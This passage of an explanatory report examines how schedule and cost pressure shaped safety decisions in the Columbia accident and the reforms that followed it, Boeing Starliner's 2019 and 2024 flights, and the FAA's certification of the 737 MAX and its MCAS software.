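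The engineers learned that they would have to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures. They could not do so without knowing how bad the damage was, and they wanted the pictures to find that out. The Board saw this as a reversal of the burden of proof. Rocha drafted an email saying the decision was "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

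Unlike Thiokol's engineers, the team eventually agreed with management. On 24 January, it reported that its analysis showed no threat to a safe return, but stressed how uncertain the analysis was. Don McCormack, who summarised the work for Ham's meeting, mentioned the uncertainty only briefly, and Ham asked him to confirm that the damage would require nothing more than repairs after landing. Two days later, Rocha accepted the last part of the analysis. Managers therefore had no clear warning to overrule, though they had turned down the pictures that might have led to one.

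NASA believed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing during the flight, but nobody had checked whether that was right. After the accident, the Board asked NASA to study whether Atlantis could have rescued the astronauts or whether they could have patched the wing themselves. The Board thought a rescue or repair might have brought them home.

### How far the date explains the decisions

When the Board asked whether there had been undue pressure to launch Node 2 on time, several senior managers firmly said no. Workers in both programmes described strong pressure, and some had begun to worry about safety. The Board agreed with the workers. The workers spoke after the accident, when people tend to remember their doubts, but the monthly charts and the screensaver came before it, so the evidence of pressure is strong.

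The pressure's effect on particular decisions is harder to show, and the Board described it inconsistently. It wrote in one passage that pressure from headquarters "unquestionably affected Columbia", but its formal finding was only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including the one about STS-112. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. The Board cited no record of anyone assigning an action rather than declaring an anomaly in order to protect Node 2. It relied mainly on the fact that managers broke with past practice just when they had almost no time to spare. Managers also had a deadline unrelated to Node 2, because the crew waiting on the Station would have exceeded the 180-day limit if STS-113 had slipped beyond early December. And since NASA had treated foam as a maintenance problem for about ten years, managers might have accepted the October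 strike even on a relaxed schedule.

There is more direct evidence of what managers were thinking during the flight itself. On 21 January, Ham looked up the argument that had cleared STS-113 and told Dittemore by email that it "was lousy then and still is". She was also helping to manage the next mission, STS-114, which was due in about a month and which NASA might have had to delay if that argument failed. The Board concluded that managers worried mostly about the strike's effect on the schedule, rather than on Columbia. Managers who were already sure that foam could not hurt an orbiter had little else to worry about. The Board's conclusion does not prove that they refused the pictures for the sake of Node 2. Their recorded reasons concerned Columbia's own timetable, the cost, and their belief that pictures would be of little use.

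The postponed analysis might not have saved Columbia either. If the tank project had reported on 5 December, NASA would have had six weeks to act before the launch. But its engineers misunderstood why foam came off. They had been making small holes in it to release trapped gas, and tests after the accident showed that mechanisms they had long considered a prime cause could not operate in flight conditions, so a report delivered on time could have recommended another ineffective repair.

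The House Committee on Science's *NASA's Response to the Columbia Report* (2004) records a hearing on 10 September 2003 at which O'Keefe accepted all the Board's findings on NASA's behalf. When the chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, raised the pressure created by Node 2 and asked whether NASA's new flight plan was realistic, O'Keefe answered about future flights, saying NASA would return to flight when it was "fit to fly and not one day before". Another member asked when he had first heard that foam might threaten the shuttle, and he said after the accident. He had attended six launches and could not recall anyone mentioning it. If he remembered correctly, his managers had given him monthly updates on the days left before Node 2 but had not told him about the foam.

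The Board also looked beyond the schedule for causes. In the second part of its report, *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), it wrote that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". The shuttle budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, while NASA cut staff and handed some safety oversight to contractors. Safety representatives attended the meetings about Columbia's wing but did not challenge the analysis. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before, because Boeing had just moved that work to a new office.

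These causes are partly connected to the Node 2 date, which itself came out of an effort to save money. But a later date alone would not have given the analyst more experience or made the safety staff more willing to object.

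## What NASA changed after the two shuttle losses

After both accidents, investigators asked NASA to make its safety staff more independent and to plan only as many flights as it could support. NASA adopted many of these changes after Challenger, but budget cuts and reorganisations had undone much of that work by the time Columbia was lost. The second set of reforms therefore went further and took some decisions away from the managers responsible for the schedule.

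### What the Rogers Commission asked for

In its *Report to the President* (1986), the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recommended, as its main safety measure, a new headquarters office for safety, reliability and quality assurance. Its head would report directly to the NASA Administrator and have "direct authority" over safety work throughout the agency. The office would have enough staff for the job and be independent of the programmes it oversaw. The Commission also wanted the shuttle programme manager to control both the money and the work at the NASA centres, because project managers had felt more accountable to their own centres than to the programme.

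The Rogers Commission asked NASA for a policy on imposing and removing launch constraints, such as the one Mulloy had waived six times. It also asked NASA to record its readiness reviews and mission management meetings, and to have the crew's commander or a representative attend the readiness review. But none of its nine groups of recommendations gave an engineer who disagreed with a launch a formal way to appeal.

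To reduce schedule pressure, the Commission told NASA to set a flight rate that matched its resources and to limit late changes to cargo. It also said the country had to stop relying on the shuttle as its main way into space, because that reliance had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often. The Commission told NASA to stop taking parts from one orbiter to supply another and to stop waiving structural inspections. Before Challenger's last flight, managers had waived 60 of 146 required inspections, seven of them for the second time, to limit the delay while they finished a new inspection plan.

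### What NASA set up

President Reagan relieved some of the schedule pressure in August 1986 by ending NASA's launches of private satellites. The Air Force and the intelligence agencies also stopped depending on the shuttle. Between the resumption of flights and the loss of Columbia, NASA averaged about six flights a year, a quarter of the rate it had once projected for 1990.

The safety office opened in July 1986 and soon began studying in-flight anomalies, overtime and the shortage of spare parts. Its head also signed the certificate confirming that a shuttle was ready to fly. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA never gave the office the direct authority the Commission had recommended. Headquarters wrote safety policy, while each centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and depended on the programmes for money. NASA also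 abolished the post of chief engineer when it created the office.

An earlier reform at NASA was similarly incomplete. After a fire killed three astronauts in a ground test in 1967, Congress made the agency create separate safety offices, but their funding stayed linked to the programmes they were supposed to oversee.

### Who paid the safety staff

In 1990, GAO warned that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. The centres' safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they checked. GAO recommended central funding, but NASA had not introduced it by 2003. A programme "bought" safety services from a centre, so its budget affected how much checking it received. The Board believed that safety staff could not advise a programme independently when it funded their jobs.

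The reporting lines were also poor. At Johnson Space Center, one official held four safety roles, which let him represent the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at important points in the process. He organised a pre-launch safety review for headquarters and also advised the programme manager on safety, so he was expected to assess his own work independently. The programme manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had only one safety staff member.

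Budget cuts made all this worse. In 1994, the White House budget office insisted that any overspending on the Space Station come out of the human spaceflight budget, in which the shuttle was the only other large programme. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the Station. Reducing the workforce became the main way to save money:

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
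| Contractors and NASA employees | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |
| NASA employees only | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA employees at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |

These figures cover everyone who worked on the shuttle, so they do not show how many safety posts NASA cut. But the government lost a larger share of its people than the contractors did, just as it was giving them more responsibility. In 1996, NASA began moving most shuttle operations into a single contract with United Space Alliance. NASA switched from "oversight", in which government inspectors checked the work, to "insight", in which they relied more on reviews and performance measures. The number of mandatory inspection points fell by more than half.

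The effects were not obvious at first. In November 1996, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the 1967 fire to advise NASA, concluded that the new contract had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, a team chartered by NASA found that the programme was using past success to justify greater risk, and that employees were getting mixed messages from staff cuts and pressure to fly more missions to the Station.

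In July 2002, six months before Columbia's last launch, another task force reported that NASA had no truly independent safety function that could stop a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving an independent safety body one of "three keys" to a launch. NASA and the operating contractor would hold the others. The Board thought this imperfect, but agreed that someone independent needed the power to stop preparations.

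This history shows that NASA's safety staff were poorly placed to object, but not that anyone kept quiet to protect a salary, and the Board identified no safety officer who had. The Board argued that cost and schedule pressure could influence safety discussions without anyone intending it. The people checking the programme also usually had less data and fewer analysts than the programme itself. Separate funding would not have corrected the safety office's mistaken foam estimate of October 2002 unless it also paid for people who could do the analysis.

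### Moving the waiver out of the programme

The Board considered grounding the shuttle for good, but decided it could keep flying if NASA changed who held authority over it. Better procedures alone would not be enough, the Board concluded. The programme manager was responsible for cost, schedule and safety, and also controlled technical requirements and exceptions to them. A manager who was running late could therefore approve an exception to stay on schedule.

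The Board's main remedy was an independent technical authority, a group of engineers funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. This group would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. If NASA had had such a group in 2002, the programme could not have decided on its own to treat the October foam loss as an "action".

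The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA's headquarters safety office to have direct control of all the shuttle's safety staff, and its own budget to pay for them. The Rogers Commission had asked for much the same, so the Board tried to make the request harder to ignore. Its *A Look Ahead* (2003) made a detailed plan for the new authority and the independent safety programme one condition for resuming flights. It also called for NASA to then report to Congress on its progress every year.

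Before flying again, NASA also had to adopt a flight schedule that matched its resources. The Board accepted that deadlines were useful to managers, but wanted NASA to re-examine them regularly and recognise any extra risk taken to meet them. Another recommendation was to require pictures of the shuttle in orbit on every flight, so engineers would no longer have to prove they needed them.

The Board looked mainly to the US Navy for evidence that separate authority could work. The Navy began its SUBSAFE programme two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Under SUBSAFE, a programme manager needed approval from both the organisation that owned a safety requirement and the one that verified compliance before adjusting it. The Navy's reactor programme had a similar separation. Its director served for at least eight years, and when nobody offered a minority opinion on a proposal, its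 leaders examined the proposal more critically themselves. By 2003 the programme had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident.

The Board's other model was The Aerospace Corporation, which checked Air Force rockets from the design stage and certified in a formal letter that each was ready for launch. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for rockets that went through this process, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets.

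This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The rocket comparison does not show whether the two groups had equally difficult launches or equally mature designs. The Navy had relatively steady funding for submarine safety and long experience with its machines, while the entire shuttle fleet had spent only about three years in orbit. A separate technical authority was one of many differences between these organisations and NASA, so nobody can say how much of their safety came from it.

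### A waiver for a weak ring

A decision shortly before Columbia's last launch shows what the new arrangement would change. Metal rings attached the shuttle's boosters to its fuel tank. NASA required each ring to withstand 1.4 times the greatest load it was expected to face, but tests showed that several were much weaker than that. According to the Board, the chair of a meeting on the tank lowered the requirement to 1.25 times that load to accommodate the launch schedule, after a cursory briefing and without a full technical review. The rings did not cause the accident.

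Under the Board's design, the chair could not have done this. The project would have had to ask the technical authority for a waiver, and engineers responsible for the standard rather than the launch date would have examined the test results. If they refused, the project would have had to fit a stronger ring or delay the flight. Even with a waiver, the programme manager could still have decided against flying.

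NASA's later management rules set out what happens if the two sides cannot agree, which the Board had not done in detail. A project manager who wants relief from a technical requirement needs the signature of the person who holds technical authority for it. If the remaining risk could injure someone, the programme manager must formally accept it, the technical authority must agree that it is acceptable, and the people who will be exposed to it, or their representatives, must consent.

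Anyone who thinks a decision is wrong can file a formal dissent. The dissenter and the decision-maker write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing, then take the question to the next level of management, and if necessary as high as the Administrator. The project keeps a record of the outcome. On the eve of Challenger's launch, this process would have given Boisjoly and Thompson a way to take their objections above their managers. They would still have had to use it within a few hours, against the wishes of their employer's largest customer on the project.

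The number of waivers matters as well as who signs them. In 2003, the shuttle had 4,222 parts in the most critical categories, and 3,233 of them were flying with waivers. More than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. An independent authority that inherited this many waivers could easily spend its time renewing them, unless it had enough engineers to question them.

### What became of the design

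NASA announced the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in July 2003, a month before the Board reported. The centre, based at Langley Research Center in Virginia, brings together specialists from inside and outside NASA to run their own tests and analyses of difficult problems. Any employee can ask it to look into a concern. It advises programmes and does not grant their waivers, but people who doubt a programme's analysis can ask it for another, an option Columbia's engineers did not have.

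NASA gave the independent technical authority to its chief engineer, a post it had restored. In 2006, under a new Administrator, Michael Griffin, it routed the authority through the directors of the NASA centres. The engineers who held it still did not report to programme managers or depend on them for funding. But the change departed from the Board's plan for an authority funded directly by headquarters. It also relied on the centres to be independent of the programmes, although the Rogers Commission had found managers at one centre, Marshall, too inclined to keep problems inside it.

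The change made sense because a separate safety organisation can lose touch with the work. The Board itself had found that NASA's system safety engineers were cut off from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on design. Reviewers who arrive late and know less than the designers are easy to ignore, much as the weapons testers in GAO's study were. But putting reviewers inside the programme also carries a risk. At Kennedy, quality inspectors belonged to the directorate that prepared the shuttles for launch, and the Board feared they would become too familiar with the work to judge it properly.

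The Navy gave the power to refuse to the engineers who wrote and maintained the requirements, not only to a safety office overseeing them. These engineers took part in the design throughout, so they knew the machine as well as the programme's staff did. The reactor programme also rotated senior headquarters staff through field posts. NASA's 2006 arrangement was closer to the Navy's approach than a separate headquarters body would have been, provided that centre directors backed engineers who said no.

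Neither version prevents the person at the top from overruling the reviewers, as Griffin did in 2006. Foam had come off the tank again on the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005. At the readiness review for the next flight, in June 2006, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor recorded their objections to launching before NASA had redesigned some of the tank's foam. Griffin heard their arguments and decided to launch. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the Station and wait for rescue, so the main risk was to the vehicle. He also argued that waiting would create worse schedule pressure later, because the remaining flights would be squeezed into the last years before the fleet's planned retirement in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor did not press their objections because they agreed that the crew would have a refuge.

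The schedule had therefore influenced a launch decision again, and two senior reviewers had failed to stop the launch. But they had stated their objection openly to the person with the final say, who gave his reasons and took responsibility for the risk. In 1986, Thiokol's objection had never reached the officials who made the final decision.

The shuttle landed safely, as did every other flight until the fleet retired in 2011. That is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of completing all 22 flights after Columbia safely was about two in three.

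## Boeing Starliner's 2019 test flight and the tests that were not run

After the last shuttle retired in 2011, American astronauts could reach the Space Station only in Russian Soyuz capsules. NASA decided to buy rides rather than build another spacecraft. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts for two new capsules, Boeing's Starliner for $4.2 billion and SpaceX's Crew Dragon for $2.6 billion. The companies would own and operate the capsules, while NASA would set the safety requirements, certify each capsule and pay for flights. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), NASA wanted two different systems so that it could keep flying if one was late or grounded.

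Boeing therefore designed Starliner, tested it and managed its schedule. NASA had the final say on whether astronauts could fly in it, but saw much less of the work than it had with the shuttle. NASA's investigators later wrote, in a passage that Behind the Black reproduced, that the rules had "prohibited" the agency's teams "from providing feedback during key design phases". The technical authority that NASA set up after Columbia relied on engineers who knew the spacecraft in detail, and this arrangement gave them less chance to learn about Starliner.

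NASA originally hoped for crewed flights in 2015, but by late 2019 Boeing and SpaceX were both at least two years behind their contract schedules. SpaceX had flown an uncrewed Crew Dragon to the Station in March, but a test in April destroyed one of its capsules. NASA was also running out of Soyuz seats and expected the crew on the American side of the Station to fall from three to one in the spring of 2020.

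Five weeks before Starliner's first flight, NASA's Office of Inspector General published *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019). The auditors found that NASA, to save time, was letting Boeing and SpaceX postpone or change demonstrations planned for their uncrewed flights. They warned that this, together with the unsolved technical problems, "may elevate the risk of a significant system failure". According to SpaceNews, Boeing replied that it had already "retired nearly all possible risk".

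### The clock error

Starliner lifted off without a crew on 20 December 2019, on a United Launch Alliance (ULA) Atlas V rocket. About half an hour later, the capsule had to fire its own engines to reach a stable orbit and begin heading for the International Space Station.

Starliner's software timed this burn with a clock set from the rocket's computer. That computer holds the correct time only from the last phase of the countdown, so Starliner should have waited until then to read it, but Boeing's code left out the instruction to wait. Starliner read the time hours too early, and its clock was about 11 hours ahead when it separated from the rocket. The software skipped the burn because, by that clock, the moment for it had long passed.

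Controllers in Houston had to command the burn by radio, and trouble with the communications link delayed them. Meanwhile the capsule used so much fuel that it could no longer reach the Station. NASA and Boeing cancelled the docking and landed the capsule two days after launch.

### The thruster error

While Starliner was in orbit, engineers searched the rest of its software for similar problems. They found one that would have affected the return.

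Starliner has a crew module, which lands under parachutes, and a service module, which provides propulsion and burns up in the atmosphere. While the two are joined, the crew module's computers control the thrusters. After they separate, a controller in the service module takes over and steers the service module away from the crew module. The controller then needs a different "jet map", the data on which thrusters and valves to use. Boeing had based the controller on a design from another programme, and the documents describing how it connected to Starliner listed only the map for the joined spacecraft.

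With the wrong map, the service module could have hit the crew module and damaged its heat shield or made it unstable. Engineers sent up corrected software about three hours before landing, and the crew module came down safely in New Mexico.

The public learned of this error only on 6 February 2020, when a member of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said it could have caused a "catastrophic spacecraft failure". The Space Review's *Starliner software setback* reports that Boeing vice president Jim Chilton said he did not think engineers would have found the thruster error if the clock error had not prompted them to look. Without the clock error, the capsule might therefore have docked and then begun its return with the wrong jet map.

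### Which tests would have found the errors

Boeing had tested the software in segments, each covering one part of the mission. For the launch, it sent boxes of Starliner's electronics to ULA in Denver and ran a joint simulation with the rocket. The simulation stopped when the capsule separated. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, John Mulholland, who managed the Starliner programme, said that running the simulation "for a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the missed burn.

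Boeing did test the software for the service module's departure. But the real controller was in New Mexico for test firings of the thrusters, so the software team used an emulator to simulate it. The emulator did not have the correct map either, and the test revealed nothing wrong. By the time of the flight, the real controller was back in the laboratory, where engineers ran the same sequence on it and found the error.

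Critics focused on the lack of an end-to-end test, a single simulation that follows the whole mission. Running one from launch to docking with the rocket's real timing data should have exposed the clock error. But an end-to-end test of the return would still have missed the thruster error if Boeing had used the same emulator. Boeing needed both longer simulations and the right hardware to catch the two errors.

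Mulholland may well have been right to say that his team had done "an abundance of testing", but no amount of the kind of testing Boeing was doing could have revealed either error.

### Did the schedule cause the gaps?

Mulholland gave several reasons for testing in segments. A single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, the team thought it more logical to run many tests of shorter phases, and nobody had recognised how much depended on the clock. Weitering's *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* (2020) reports that Mulholland said Boeing had considered the tests "adequate and comprehensive" at the time, and that he denied anyone had knowingly taken a shortcut. According to SpaceNews, he also told reporters that saving money was not the reason for the gaps.

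Mulholland had an obvious interest in saying so, because Boeing was behind its rival and had to absorb most of its own extra costs under a fixed-price contract. But NASA's published summaries of its joint investigation with Boeing describe failures in design, coding and testing, with "no simple cause". They do not describe anyone cutting a test to keep the December date.

The use of an emulator is the best hint that time pressure affected the testing. The team chose to run an important test without the real controller rather than wait for it to come back from New Mexico, and might have waited if it had had more time. But engineers also use emulators on projects with no urgent deadline, because several groups often need the same hardware.

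The schedule is harder to blame for the missing end-to-end run. A programme already years late could have spared 25 hours, though preparing such a long simulation and repeating it after each failure would probably have taken more time. But extending the Denver simulation by some minutes would have taken very little work, so more likely nobody thought those minutes mattered.

The evidence that schedule pressure caused the harm is therefore weaker than for Challenger or Columbia, where investigators had testimony and messages from managers worried about launch dates. *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, concluded that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing and had accepted its unrealistic schedules, and that this led to shortfalls in hardware, software, propulsion and simulator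 testing. This conclusion about the whole programme makes a link between the schedule and the poor software testing more plausible, but it does not show that Boeing stopped the Denver simulation early to save time.

### Eighty recommendations

The joint review team listed 61 corrective actions in March 2020 and raised the total to 80 in July. NASA did not publish the full list, which it called proprietary, but did publish the categories:

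| Category | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Testing and simulation | 21 |
| Software requirements | 10 |
| Process and operations, including reviews | 35 |
| Software updates | 7 |
| Knowledge capture and hardware changes | 7 |

One recommendation addressed both weaknesses in the tests by requiring Boeing to run an end-to-end test before every flight, using as much of the real flight hardware as possible (ClickOrlando, 2020). Boeing also promised to specify which equipment had to be in the laboratory before a qualification test could start, and began rechecking about a million lines of code.

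NASA accepted part of the blame. "Our NASA oversight was insufficient", its head of human spaceflight, Douglas Loverro, said in Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software*. NASA had earlier considered a full review of Boeing's working culture, like one it had done at SpaceX, but reportedly chose a much smaller one because of the cost. After the flight, it ordered the full review, planned more software audits and placed some of its staff with Boeing's programmers. It also declared the flight a "high visibility close call", a label it had used about 24 times since 2004.

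### The crewed flight of 2024

Boeing had set aside $410 million, largely to cover a possible second uncrewed flight, and later decided to fly one. NASA at first aimed for December 2020, but the flight took place in 2022.

Starliner also had a thruster problem that the software corrections did not address. Tests before the 2019 flight indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for, and thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without settling the question. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said the earlier investigations had often stopped before finding the direct cause, then applied a fix or accepted the failure as unexplained. Shuttle managers had treated burnt O-rings and lost foam in much the same way.

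On 5 June 2024, Starliner launched with the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Five thrusters failed as it approached the Station. The capsule could not move forward, and the crew no longer had full control of its motion. Troubleshooting restored four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked.

NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the astronauts could safely return in the capsule. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes how some participants felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had described the same reversal of the burden of proof after Challenger. In Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026), one unnamed participant recalled, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed."

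Even so, NASA made the cautious choice and brought Starliner back empty in September. Wilmore and Williams stayed on the Station until March 2025, when a Crew Dragon took them home after 286 days in space. During Starliner's descent, a thruster on the crew module failed, leaving only one to control the same movement. Investigators found that losing the remaining thruster too would have killed anyone on board.

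The officials who decided this could refuse to use the capsule and still get the crew home, because NASA had paid for a second one. NASA's managers had no such option in 1986 and did not look for one in 2003. But wanting to keep two companies flying had also given managers a reason to defend Starliner. NASA acknowledged in February 2026 that this goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during the mission and just after it.

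### Always six months from launch

NASA first let its Commercial Crew Program, which had managed the contract, investigate the flight. In February 2025 it appointed an independent team, which interviewed 66 people. NASA released the team's report a year later and declared the flight a "Type A mishap", its most serious category.

The losses of Challenger and Columbia belong to the same category, but so does any accident that causes at least $2 million in damage. Isaacman put the cost of Starliner's accident at about $200 million and said he was not comparing it with the shuttle disasters. The Inspector General criticised NASA for taking 21 months to classify the accident. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, thought an early declaration would have made it much clearer during the mission who had to decide on the crew's return.

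The investigators named three root causes: NASA's hands-off contracting, Boeing's inadequate systems engineering, and a culture in the NASA programme that put the companies' success ahead of technical rigour. They did not name the schedule as a root cause, but they criticised how the programme set launch dates. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, a planned launch was within six months. They wrote that this had exhausted staff and "dictated a restrictive risk reduction initiative" (quoted in SpaceQ, 2026).

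Starliner's engineers lacked time even though the programme was years late, because the delays came as a series of short extensions. When the next launch is always a few months away, a redesign that needs a year looks like a delay, even if the programme then slips by more than a year anyway. This may help explain why NASA flew a crew with thrusters whose heating problem it had known about since before 2019. It explains much less about the missing software tests, because the five years of extensions began only about six months before the first flight.

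Isaacman said in February 2026 that NASA should stop setting "endless target launch dates" it could not meet. He also kept the goal of having two companies carry astronauts, although the investigators had linked that goal to excessive risk. In September, NASA committed to flying Starliner again without a crew. According to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026), no astronauts will fly in it before 2028, because the remaining safety redesigns will take months, if not years.

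## The 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer's own staff

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 and bringing the total to 346. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs. On each flight, false readings from a sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

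The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. NASA saw too little of Boeing's work on Starliner, and the FAA went further with the 737 MAX by authorising Boeing's own employees to approve much of the design on its behalf.

### Who approves an airliner

Before a manufacturer can sell a new airliner in the United States, the FAA must issue a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets federal safety rules. For each rule, the manufacturer submits analyses or test results, and someone has to make a "finding of compliance", a decision that this evidence is good enough.

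A company that modifies an approved design can apply for an amended certificate instead of a new one. Reviewers then assess only the changes and whatever they affect. Boeing did this for the MAX, the twelfth derivative of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing listed 201 significant differences from the previous 737.

The law lets the FAA delegate findings of compliance to qualified people outside the government, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, which lets an authorised company run a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. During the MAX programme, the Boeing employees in this role were called authorised representatives, and they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests when they judged Boeing's designs.

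The FAA remained legally responsible for the certificate. Its Boeing office in Seattle made the findings that the FAA had not delegated and supervised Boeing's unit. Other FAA staff evaluated Boeing's assumptions about pilots and how much training pilots would need. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the Seattle office had only 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing engineers, or one for every 60. According to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), which cites these figures, FAA engineers had once directly supervised the individuals who acted for them, but under the new arrangement they moved to "systems oversight" of the company's unit. NASA had made a similar change when it moved from inspecting shuttle work to reviewing its contractor's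 performance.

Regulators delegate to gain expertise as well as staff, because the people who best understand a new flight-control computer usually work for the company that designed it. Most aviation authorities use such people, and delegation has a good overall record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by an international team of specialists, reports that US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years and that the worldwide average over five years was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. But many of the aircraft in that record received their certificates before 2005. The FAA certified Boeing's 787 under the newer arrangement and had to ground it in 2013 after two battery fires. Federal accident investigators found that both the FAA and Boeing's authorised representatives had missed serious deficiencies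 in the battery's design.

### The race with Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its small airliner with new engines that it said would use up to 15% less fuel. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told employees that Boeing would probably design a completely new small aircraft for the end of the decade. He said customers could not see why putting new engines on an existing one made sense.

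That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing gave up the new design and offered a 737 with new engines. In July, American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and pledged to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them with the new engines. One industry analyst estimated that modifying the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft.

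Competition shaped the aircraft before any safety review began. The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could lead to a stall. Boeing added MCAS to push the nose back down.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX after a computer course, without simulator training. Simulator sessions cost airlines money, and some customers had too few simulators. In a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. The discount was a modest share of the profit on each MAX, which the credit-rating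 agency Moody's estimated at $12 to $15 million. But Boeing had also advertised the saving to other airlines, two years before the FAA decided what training to require.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this goal affected safety features. In 2013 an engineer suggested a computed airspeed reading, like the one on the 787, which pilots could compare with the measured airspeed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from part of the current rule on crew alerts. The company argued that a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which warning to handle first, would be impractical and too expensive. Some experts believe such a system might have reduced the confusion on both flights.

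Senior managers also kept a countdown clock in their conference room, set first for the day when Boeing would power up the aircraft and then for its first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called it an "excitement generator" and said that one of the team's mantras was "the value of a day". After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. To save money, the programme had cut 2,000 hours in 2012 from avionics regression testing, which checks that changes to a system have not broken something that used to work. Nobody has shown that those hours would have exposed the fault in MCAS.

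There is plenty of evidence of commercial pressure, but less of a rushed review. Regulators took a little under five years to approve Boeing's application, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review treated as typical for a large programme. Boeing's promise about training concerned cost, not a date, but it affected the review much as a deadline would have, because Boeing had told customers the outcome before regulators had examined the aircraft.

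### How MCAS went through the review

Boeing first told the FAA about MCAS in June 2012, in a brief entry in a long list of changes. Boeing had designed the software for high-speed turns that tighten steadily, and this early version was relatively mild.

In November 2012, Boeing used a simulator to test what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. A company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. One pilot's reaction is weak evidence about pilots in general, but a test pilot should do at least as well as most airline crews, so the result was a good reason to run more trials. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives knew of it, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them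 told the FAA. Boeing said it had no obligation to share the documents.

In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to present it as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on the 737. An authorised representative agreed, and the committee found no evidence that this person informed the FAA either.

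The MAX had two sensors, one on each side of the nose, that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, known as the angle of attack. The MCAS software used only one of them at a time. In December 2015, a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with this design.

Boeing made the most important change in March 2016, a year before certification. The MAX did not yet meet the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall, so Boeing expanded MCAS to work at low speeds and gave it more power to move the horizontal stabiliser, the surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down. Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign. Teal later told the committee's investigators that he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds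 to react. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Without the description, the FAA board that evaluated training did not fully understand what MCAS did. In August 2016, the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it thought pilots could finish in about two hours.

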